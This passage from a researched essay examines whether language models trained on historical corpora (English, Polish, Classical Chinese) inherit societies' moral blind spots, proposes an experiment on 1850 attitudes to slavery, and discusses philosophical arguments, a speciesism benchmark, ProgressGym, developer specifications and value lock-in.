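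It is also unclear which version of Talkie gave these verdicts. *Time Machine Experiments* describes it in one appendix as instruction-tuned, a form of post-training, but says in another that it had no instruction tuning. If it was tuned, modern feedback may have softened some of its answers. People in the study thought less highly of the moral values of a century ago after talking with Talkie.

None of the twelve sentences concerns slavery or colonial rule. The one on marriage comes closest to the racial wrongs discussed in earlier sections. In 1930 thirty American states banned marriages between white people and people of other races, while Britain had no such law. English text of the period came from both countries, so Talkie's verdict could reflect American writers, British writers who shared their prejudice, or both. We can't tell which from an answer based on a single English corpus.

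### Polish and Chinese models

Models in other languages make it possible to compare societies of the same period. For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small models on about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. The largest has 349 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as TypewriterLM. When Kocur had it complete a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it gave the year as 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince.

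Kocur also gave two of the models the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", which refers to a province that Austria then ruled. The smaller model generated text that blamed Jewish tavern-keepers for drunkenness and called them unfit for public office. The larger one generated an imitation population report with invented figures, including 700,000 foreign Jews in the province and an earlier total of 82,000 Jews.

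Neutral prompts produced milder results. Kocur took openings from documents that named no national, ethnic or religious group, and collected 2,577 continuations from the largest model. Of these, 320 mentioned such a group. He read 32 of the 320 and judged three to be prejudiced. If those 32 are typical, about 1 percent of all the continuations were prejudiced, though three cases are far too few to establish a reliable rate.

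Some prompts are more likely than others to produce prejudiced text. Newspapers that printed columns on "the Jewish question" were often hostile to Jews, so a model that continues the phrase accurately will often produce hostile text. This shows that the prejudice was in the corpus and that the model can reproduce it, but not how the model would answer if someone simply asked whether Jews should hold office. The measured share of prejudiced passages also depends on the judge. When Kocur tried to automate the judging, five modern models applied his written definition of prejudice to nearly the same set of passages, and the share they classified as prejudiced ranged from 6 to 40 percent.

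A vintage model is harder to build when the books have no dates. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) wanted a Classical Chinese model whose training texts ended in 1840, but the available collections gave at best the dynasty of each book. Liu first dated books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. This method confused the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, with the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. Liu then had a modern language model sort most of the books using their titles, categories and opening characters, and applied further rules. The new corpus has 12,262 books, and the model trained on it has 983 million parameters.

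Liu then searched the new corpus for later text, using signs that the rules had not used. At least four whole books may date from after 1840, and one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of the tests on the finished model revealed this material. So a vintage model can pass a leakage test even though it was trained on later authors, which is a serious problem if a few of them wrote about the moral question under study.

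Liu's most useful result for moral research comes from three smaller models of the same design. One was trained on text up to 1644 and another on text up to 1840. The third was trained on the 1840 corpus plus some later court records and books, which added 2.7 percent to the corpus. Liu measured how well each model predicted official histories of particular years. The added records begin in the 1820s, and the third model did better than the 1840 model from that decade on and about equally well on earlier decades. Researchers could use the same method to test whether small, known changes to a corpus affect a model's moral verdicts, which Liu did not test.

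These models allow a rough comparison between societies. A researcher could ask TypewriterLM and the largest Polish model whether Jews in Galicia should have the same rights as their neighbours. The English and American authors in TypewriterLM's corpus would be contemporary outsiders to Galicia. But the English model is far larger and the question would need translating, so a difference in the answers might come from model size or translation.

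Texts in one language can also come from several societies. By the borders of 1914, 62 percent of Kocur's scanned documents came from Austria-Hungary, 23 percent from the Russian Empire and 6 percent from Germany. Kocur published a place for most of them, so someone could train a separate model on each empire's Polish press. TypewriterLM's corpus is mainly American with some British text, and Luo and colleagues say they did not study how the mix of sources affects the model. None of these projects varied only the countries in a corpus, so none shows whether foreign text can change a model's verdict.

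### An experiment with an 1850 cutoff

Answering the question about the Charleston model would require an experiment of that kind. Researchers could train four models of the same design on equal amounts of text published by the end of 1850.

| Model | Training text |
|---|---|
| Southern | Texts from the slaveholding states |
| American | Texts from all the states |
| American and foreign | Half American texts, half foreign texts |
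| Foreign but silent | The same, with foreign passages about slavery replaced by foreign passages on other subjects |

The silent model controls for the loss of American text. The corpora are equal in size, so adding foreign text means removing American text. The mixed model is therefore trained on fewer Southern defences of slavery, which alone could change its answers. The silent model loses the same amount of American text, so any difference between the two models must come from what foreign writers said about slavery or from chance variation between training runs. The researchers would train each model several times to measure that variation.

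The American model's training data would include texts by northern abolitionists, which might be enough to make the model condemn slavery even without foreign texts. The researchers should therefore repeat the comparison without American abolitionist texts. The Southern corpus would need less pruning, because mobs and postmasters had already removed most such texts.

The corpora should also contain similar shares of newspapers, sermons, law reports and novels from similar years. Language is harder to match, because Haitian and Mexican authors mostly wrote in French and Spanish, and a modern translation could bring in modern wording. A first version could use only English texts, but it would leave out the Haitian authors, whose judgment of slavery was least influenced by British and American campaigners.

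To guard against leakage, the researchers would have to date every volume, not just every series. They could also use Liu's method and add a small, known amount of text from after 1865 to one copy of the Southern model. If a tenth of a percent changed its verdict, the other results would not be trustworthy until the corpora contained a smaller share of later text than that.

The Southern states printed much less than the North, so their texts would limit the size of all four models. A common rule of thumb calls for about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so a billion tokens would support a model of only 50 million parameters. Kocur's model of 107 million parameters wrote grammatical Polish but lost track of its characters within a few lines, and a weaker model's output on slavery might be too inconsistent to measure. One remedy is to train a single model on English from before 1772, when few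 writers objected to slavery, then continue training a separate copy on each of the four corpora. Yakura and colleagues suggest a similar design for the Second World War, in which two copies of a 1930 model are trained further toward 1950, one with texts about the war and one without. Computing need not cost much at this scale, since Kocur trained all three Polish models for about $104. Most of the work would be in finding, dating and sorting the texts.

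The models should have no post-training, so that modern raters can't influence them. They would complete sentences that name no country or point of view, such as "For one man to own another is". The researchers would list condemning and approving words in advance, using the vocabulary of the time. They would then score each model by the log odds of condemning versus approving words, averaged over many wordings. Ramezani and Xu also used log odds, but with approval as the positive side.

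The effect of foreign opinion is the mixed model's score minus the silent model's. Suppose that, for one wording, condemning words get 60 percent of the combined probability in the mixed model and 35 percent in the silent one. The odds of condemnation are then 1.5 and about 0.54, and the scores differ by about 1.0. Foreign writing about slavery would have nearly tripled the odds of condemnation over approval.

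The researchers should ask the same models whether a country ought to have a king. Most British authors thought Britain should have one, and most American authors didn't want one for their own country. If the corpus has about as many foreign passages on kings as on slavery, and adding foreign text changes both answers equally, then the models' answers depend on the amount of text on each side. Such a model would pick up foreign errors as easily as it lost local ones. If the answer on slavery changed much more, that would suggest that something besides the amount of text had an effect, perhaps the arguments themselves.

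| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The Southern model already condemns slavery | Later text may have leaked. If it has not, local texts were enough |
| The American model condemns slavery, and foreign passages add nothing | Domestic dissent was enough, or foreigners only repeated it |
| Foreign passages move the verdict against slavery | Training can give outside texts weight in a model's own verdict |
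| Foreign passages improve the model's imitation of abolitionists but leave its verdict alone | The model can describe outside opinion without being corrected by it |
| No corpus makes any difference | The texts have no influence, or the models are too weak to show it |

The researchers would need one more model, trained mostly on abolitionist writing, to interpret the last result. If even that model's answers favored slavery, the test would be too insensitive to support any conclusion.

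They should also vary the foreign share of the corpus, from half down to 10 percent and then 1 percent. Someone building a model in Charleston in 1850 could have found some British books and newspapers, but far fewer than the local press had printed. If 1 percent were enough to change the model's answer about slavery, those few texts might have led it to call slavery unjust. If it took half, a model built there would probably have defended slavery, even if it had been trained on every foreign text in the city.

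## Today: errors that all societies may share

Someone building a model in Charleston in 1850 could have included texts from countries that had already abolished slavery. If every society today commits the same wrong, someone building a model now has no such country to draw on, but could still include texts by dissenters. Some philosophers have therefore tried to estimate how likely such an error is, and to guess what it might be, without relying on foreign opinion.

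### How likely an undetected error is

Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that Western societies, and the United States in particular, are probably committing a grave wrong without knowing it. He calls wrongdoing catastrophic if it does serious harm on a large scale and many members of the society share responsibility for it. American slavery meets this definition, and he also blames people who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced.

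He argues partly by induction. Nearly every past society, he writes, oppressed people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible sincerely thought they were acting well. The Romans congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they owned slaves and crucified people. Like the Romans, we know how much our values have improved on earlier ones but not how much they still need to improve.

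Williams admits that he is no historian and that this is largely his own impression. The past cases are also not independent, since many societies went wrong for the same reasons. This weakens the induction but does not defeat it, as a rule devised by the French mathematician Laplace shows. If all of n past cases had some feature, the rule puts the chance that the next case has it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For 100 societies with a grave blind spot, that is 101/102, or 99 percent. If shared causes reduce the 100 to 5 independent cases, it is 6/7, or 86 percent.

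A better objection is that present societies differ from past ones because victims can now vote and publish, and critics can reach readers in every country. Williams replies that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. This is a good reason to expect some remaining error, but a weaker reason to expect one as bad as slavery.

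His other argument is disjunctive, meaning it adds up many separate possibilities. A society could be wrong about abortion, prisons, world poverty, war or its duties to future people. If someone is 95 percent confident that each of 15 practices is not catastrophic, and the practices are independent, the chance that none is catastrophic is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 percent, so that person should think it more likely than not that at least one is.

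| Confidence that each of 15 practices is acceptable | Chance of at least one catastrophe if errors are independent | Chance if errors always occur together |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 14% | 1% |
| 95% | 54% | 5% |
| 90% | 79% | 10% |

The result depends heavily on the starting figure, which Williams chose for illustration. It also depends on how the errors are related. Several items on his list depend on how much we owe to strangers, so a person who is wrong about one may be wrong about others, which brings the total closer to the right-hand column. Other errors exclude each other. For example, a country can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 errors excluded each other, 95 percent confidence of being right on each would leave a 75 percent chance of a catastrophe. Williams believes 54 percent is too low because a full list would include many more than 15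 errors.

A full list would also include errors that hardly anyone has considered. For example, Williams suggests, without claiming it is likely, that each human brain might contain a second consciousness controlled by the dominant one. The United States would then have 300 million slaves whom nobody has tried to help.

Neither argument identifies a particular wrong, so Williams proposes preparations that would help whatever the wrong turns out to be. He wants faster progress in science and ethics, savings to pay for sudden reforms, and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. In 1861 Congress passed a constitutional amendment that would have barred the federal government from ever abolishing slavery, but the states did not ratify it. Williams thinks even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been mistaken about slavery.

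### Appiah's three signs

In 2010 the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah suggested in the *Washington Post* how to guess which practices later generations will condemn. *What will future generations condemn us for?* (Green, 2010) quotes his three signs. First, people have already heard the arguments against the practice. Second, its defenders appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering moral counterarguments. Third, its supporters avoid learning facts that would make them face their part in it, as buyers of slave-grown sugar and cotton did. Appiah's candidates were prisons, industrial meat production, the isolation of old people in institutions, and environmental damage.

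The signs fit slavery less well than they seem to, because Hammond did give Clarkson moral arguments for it. Theologians made moral arguments for apartheid too. Anyone who waited for defenders to stop making such arguments before judging a practice wrong would have failed to recognize either wrong at its height.

The signs also fit practices that most people still accept. By 1910 Americans had been hearing the case against alcohol for decades. Drinkers defended it as an old custom and a natural pleasure, and many preferred not to think about the families that drunkards had ruined. The country banned alcohol in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933. GOOD's *What's the Present-Day Equivalent of Slavery?* reproduces Appiah's own warning that it can be hard to tell a movement like abolition from one like prohibition while it is under way. The columnist Ross Douthat then applied the signs to abortion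 and found that they fit "pretty neatly", a conclusion that many of Appiah's readers would reject.

Suppose that 10 of 100 disputed practices are seriously wrong, and that all three signs are present in 8 of those 10 and in 30 of the other 90. Of the 38 practices with all three signs, 8 would be seriously wrong, or 21 percent. That is about twice the original 10 percent, so the signs are worth checking, but most practices that show them would be acceptable.

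A correct prediction would not prove the practice wrong either. GOOD reports that Douthat expected technology to replace animal slaughter with something better. People who no longer needed farms for their meat could condemn those farms without giving anything up, and they would have the same advantages as people who judge slavery today.

### What 256 societies agree on

All societies may share an error, but they may also share moral values that could correct it. In *Moral universals* (2024), Alfano, Cheong and Curry looked for seven values in descriptions of societies around the world. The values come from the theory of "morality as cooperation", according to which moral rules exist to help people work together.

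In earlier research, Curry and other colleagues read 3,460 paragraphs about 60 societies and recorded whether each one presented any of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour as good or bad. Of the 962 judgments they recorded, 961 were "good". Alfano and his co-authors instead used a program to count words from prepared lists, such as "kept her promise" for reciprocity. They applied it to 9,653 paragraphs, about 1.6 million words, on the ethics of 256 societies.

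| Value | Found by readers in 60 societies | Found by the program in the same 60 | Found by the program in all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Loyalty to the group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Heroism | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness in dividing things | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

Differences between regions were small. But the program overcounted. Of the 579 paragraphs about the original 60 societies that it marked as being about family values, the readers had found such values in only 110. It also gives "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" the same score, so it can't distinguish praise from blame. The claim that people everywhere approve of these values therefore rests mainly on the 60 societies whose descriptions were read by people. Nearly all the descriptions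 are by ethnographers rather than members of the societies, and most are in English.

Societies could agree perfectly on these values and still not apply them to outsiders. Alfano and colleagues quote a description of the Bedouin, who saw stealing an enemy's cattle not as robbery but as "an exploit to be proud of". On Wogeo, an island off New Guinea, people thought it a good joke when their young men stole from another village's gardens. Both peoples could still respect property at home. Likewise, a Carolina planter could keep his promises, honour his parents and pay his debts to other planters while believing he had no such duties to the people he enslaved.

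Animals are further outside a society than foreigners are, since they can't make contracts or return favours. A theory that defines morality as human cooperation therefore has little room for them. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also criticises the theory for neglecting disgust and ideas of purity. Many rules about which animals people may eat involve purity, but the seven word lists have no category for it.

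### Farmed animals

The treatment of farmed animals is the most common candidate for a present-day moral catastrophe. A supporter of Williams writes in a later forum post, also called *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, that he believes in the possibility mainly because he thinks factory farming is one. According to figures cited in *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), each year people slaughter more than 70 billion farmed animals, many after a short life in crowded sheds, and kill over 100 billion farmed fish.

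The philosophical case against this usually begins with suffering. *What will future generations condemn us for?* (2010), a blog post that reprints part of Appiah's article, includes his reference to Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who held that the key question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason. On this view, anyone who would protect a dog but confine a pig in a narrow crate must identify a difference between the two animals that justifies treating them differently. Judge Tanaka made the same demand of people who wanted to treat races differently.

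The number of pigs killed matters even if each pig counts for very little. Williams supposes that a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human being and that the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness. Slaughtering the hundred million pigs that Americans kill each year would then be as wrong as killing a million people.

Defenders of present practice can reject that proportion. The American philosopher Carl Cohen argued in 1986 that animals have no rights because only members of a species capable of moral judgment have them. His critics replied that human infants can't make moral judgments either. The Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan suggested in 2016 that most people give greater weight to persons, meaning beings who can plan and reflect on themselves, rather than to their own species as such. He thought this view more defensible than simple bias. It would justify saving a human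 stranger before a pig, but it wouldn't show that a pig's pain counts for nothing, so the case against severe confinement seems stronger than the case against all killing for food. A farmer who gives animals a good life and a quick death could oppose severe confinement and still think it acceptable to kill animals for food.

Human societies disagree about this. Jainism, an Indian religion at least 2,500 years old, teaches that animals have souls and that injuring them also harms the person who does it. Observant Jains eat no meat, fish or eggs, and Jain communities run shelters for old and injured animals. Their argument does not derive from Bentham's, so the agreement between them is better evidence than if one had copied the other. But Jains make up less than half a percent of India's population. Most have traditionally drunk milk, though modern dairies have little use for male calves,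 so Jains are only partly outside the practice. It is also unclear how much weight an outsider should give to conclusions that depend on a belief in souls.

### How models judge the treatment of animals

Jotautaitė and her colleagues tested 17 models on speciesism, which they define as discrimination based on species. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet draft statements, such as a boast about a soft new pigskin jacket. Three people checked the drafts, leaving 1,003 statements. The researchers then asked each model whether each statement was speciesist and, separately, whether it was morally wrong.

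On average, the models classified 86 percent of the statements as speciesist but only 34 percent as wrong. Llama 3.3 classified the most as wrong, at 53 percent. Newer models did not consistently classify more as wrong; the figures for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were 30, 19 and 21 percent.

The gap between 86 and 34 percent does not by itself show a blind spot. A model might apply the word "speciesist" correctly and reasonably reject the claim that everything speciesist is wrong. It might also accept a remark about a jacket but criticize the conditions pigs live in if asked about them.

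The models judged some uses of animals more harshly than others, which is better evidence that they follow custom. They condemned 49 percent of the statements about fur, 38 percent of those about hunting, 30 percent about leather and 28 percent about meat. Jotautaitė and colleagues note that this ranking broadly matches Western norms. The models also condemned 69 percent of the statements about rabbits but only 27 percent of those about sheep. Sheep can suffer as rabbits can, but the rabbit statements may have involved different uses, which could explain some of the gap.

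Other tests gave more mixed results. On a questionnaire, models expressed slightly less speciesism than people do. When they had to choose whom to save, they picked one human over several animals more often than people did. But when the human and the animal had equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference for the human, which resembles Kagan's view more than simple bias toward humans. When asked to write freely, the models often excused harm to farmed animals but refused to excuse harm to other animals. Mental capacity seems unlikely to explain this difference, since pigs are farmed and hamsters are not.

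The benchmark covers only practices common in the English-speaking West and leaves out cats and dogs. It therefore can't show whether a model asked in Gujarati, which many Jains speak, would answer more as a Jain would. Models' answers in Hindi match Hindi speakers' judgments poorly, so there is little reason to expect that it would.

Children may be another source of dissent. When psychologists posed dilemmas about two sinking boats, adults favoured humans over dogs and pigs much more strongly than children did. This suggests that people learn part of the preference as they grow up. But they also learn true things, so the finding doesn't settle whether the children or the adults are right.

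### Learning the direction of moral change

If every society shares an error, a model might instead learn how moral opinions have changed and predict where they will go next. This is the idea behind ProgressGym, a collection of historical texts and models that Qiu and colleagues released in 2024. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they took Llama 3 in two sizes and further trained a copy of each on text from that century. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of each century.

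A questionnaire scores each model on 19 moral dimensions. An assistant model then learns from one century after another, and gets a higher mark the closer its scores are to a target. In one test, the target is the present century. In another, closeness to later centuries earns extra marks. In a third, the assistant's answers also become training text for the simulated people, and the mark depends on whether those people end up closer to later centuries.

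The simplest training method copies each century's preferences. Other methods try to forecast them. A straight-line forecast works like this:

predicted preference = 2 × present preference − previous preference

Here +1 means that the simulated people prefer one answer to a question, and −1 means that they prefer the other. If their preference moved from −1 to +1 between two centuries, the forecast is 2 × 1 − (−1), or +3, and the training repeats that example three times. A more complex method follows a curve and forecasts two centuries ahead.

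| Training method | Matching the present century | Anticipating later centuries | Moving simulated people toward later centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Straight-line forecast | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Curved forecast | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

These scores come from one common method of training on preferences. With that method, copying did best even at anticipating later centuries, the task Qiu and his colleagues designed the forecasts for. With another training method, the curved forecast could beat copying at that task. The researchers call their results exploratory.

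The simulated people are also doubtful evidence of what people in the past believed. Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, so the thirteenth-century copy has extensive leakage. Another modern model had cleaned the old texts and put them into modern English. The copies from different centuries gave very similar answers to some of the moral questions. Qiu and his colleagues suggest that basic morality may have changed little, but leakage could also explain the similarity.

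A more basic limit is that forecasting can speed up a change that has begun but can't start one. If people preferred the same answer in every earlier century, the previous and present preferences are both −1, and the formula gives 2 × (−1) − (−1), which is −1 again. The curved method gives the same result. A forecaster in 1700 who saw acceptance of slavery in every earlier century would have predicted that it would continue. Qiu and his colleagues recognise a related difficulty, that a forecast may not produce a new moral concept, and suggest that models might help with moral philosophy instead.

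### Whether the trend was progress

Two of the tests that Qiu and his colleagues used reward closeness to later centuries, which treats later values as better, although they say that they made no assumption about the direction of moral progress. Later values can be worse, as in the American South, where writers' defence of slavery hardened in the decades before 1850. A model that projected this trend would have predicted an even firmer defence by 1900. The Dutch Reformed Church's support for separation hardened in a similar way before the 1940s.

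A longer record would have included the earlier growth of opposition elsewhere, but to choose which record to extend, one must first judge which changes were improvements. One could try to judge this without relying on dates. A change seems more likely to be an improvement if it followed better information, or if people adopted it after hearing from the people being harmed. Abolition passes this test better than the southern defence of slavery does. The test is harder to apply to animals because they can't describe their own experience, though research on how they feel pain provides some of the information.

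### What developers ask of their models

Developers can also write down how a model should treat moral traditions, as Anthropic did in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic describes the human record of culture, history and philosophy as a better ethical resource than anything the company could write, and hopes that the flaws of Claude's time and place will not limit its ethics. Anthropic also asks Claude to behave conventionally by default, and to treat a conclusion that conflicts with values most people share as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

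That caution makes sense because a clever argument can lead a model to a terrible conclusion. How the caution affects a shared blind spot depends on which values count as common. The constitution lists opposition to exploitation among them, and an eighteenth-century model could have used that value to oppose slavery if it recognised slavery as exploitation, which most of its contemporaries did not. The constitution lets Claude reach unusual conclusions when it discusses ethics, so Claude has more room to describe a blind spot than to act against one.

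OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec says that models should take an objective point of view by default, describing the significant views on a disputed question fairly without giving undue weight to fringe ones. This would help a user whose society has suppressed an opinion that is widespread abroad. But opposition to all slaveholding was a fringe view in the year 400, and a model that weighted views by their popularity would hardly have mentioned Gregory of Nyssa, who held it. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and the trained models may behave differently.

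### Whether models make societies more alike

Widely used models could also create new shared blind spots by giving people in many countries the same advice. Qiu and his colleagues call the entrenchment of mistaken values "lock-in". They cite an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others in which people wrote about social media with help from a model that favoured one side. Both the participants' texts and their answers to a later survey moved toward that side.

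Other experiments suggest that models can make people's writing more uniform. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write essays with help from two OpenAI models. Essays by different people became more alike when the model had been further trained on human feedback, but not when it had only learned to predict text. In 2025 Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha studied 118 people in India and the United States. A model's suggestions made Indian participants' writing more like American writing, even when they described their own culture. Writing style is different from moral opinion, but the second experiment shows one society's habits spreading to another through a shared tool.

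*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) examined records of real conversations with ChatGPT. The diversity of ideas in them fell suddenly after OpenAI released new versions of its models, and stayed lower. The paper proposes a loop in which models learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn them again from what those people write. Simulations in which language models played the people produced the same kind of narrowing. The real conversations are weaker evidence for the loop, because the mix of users and their reasons for using ChatGPT may have changed at the same time. They also don't show that whole countries came to hold the same moral views.

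Even a modest effect could do damage. If the moral judgments of 20 societies have an average correlation of 0.1, the societies count as about 7 independent judges by the formula for correlated judges. If reliance on the same few models raised the correlation to 0.4, they would count as about 2. The spread of a correct opinion would be worth this loss of independence, but a later observer who saw the 20 societies agree would have more trouble telling whether the opinion was correct.

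An outside observer could not easily recover societies' separate opinions from recent text. People now publish a lot of text that AI models wrote or edited, and developers collect some of it to train new models. A corpus of newspapers from 20 countries may then contain the same model-generated view of animal farming 20 times.
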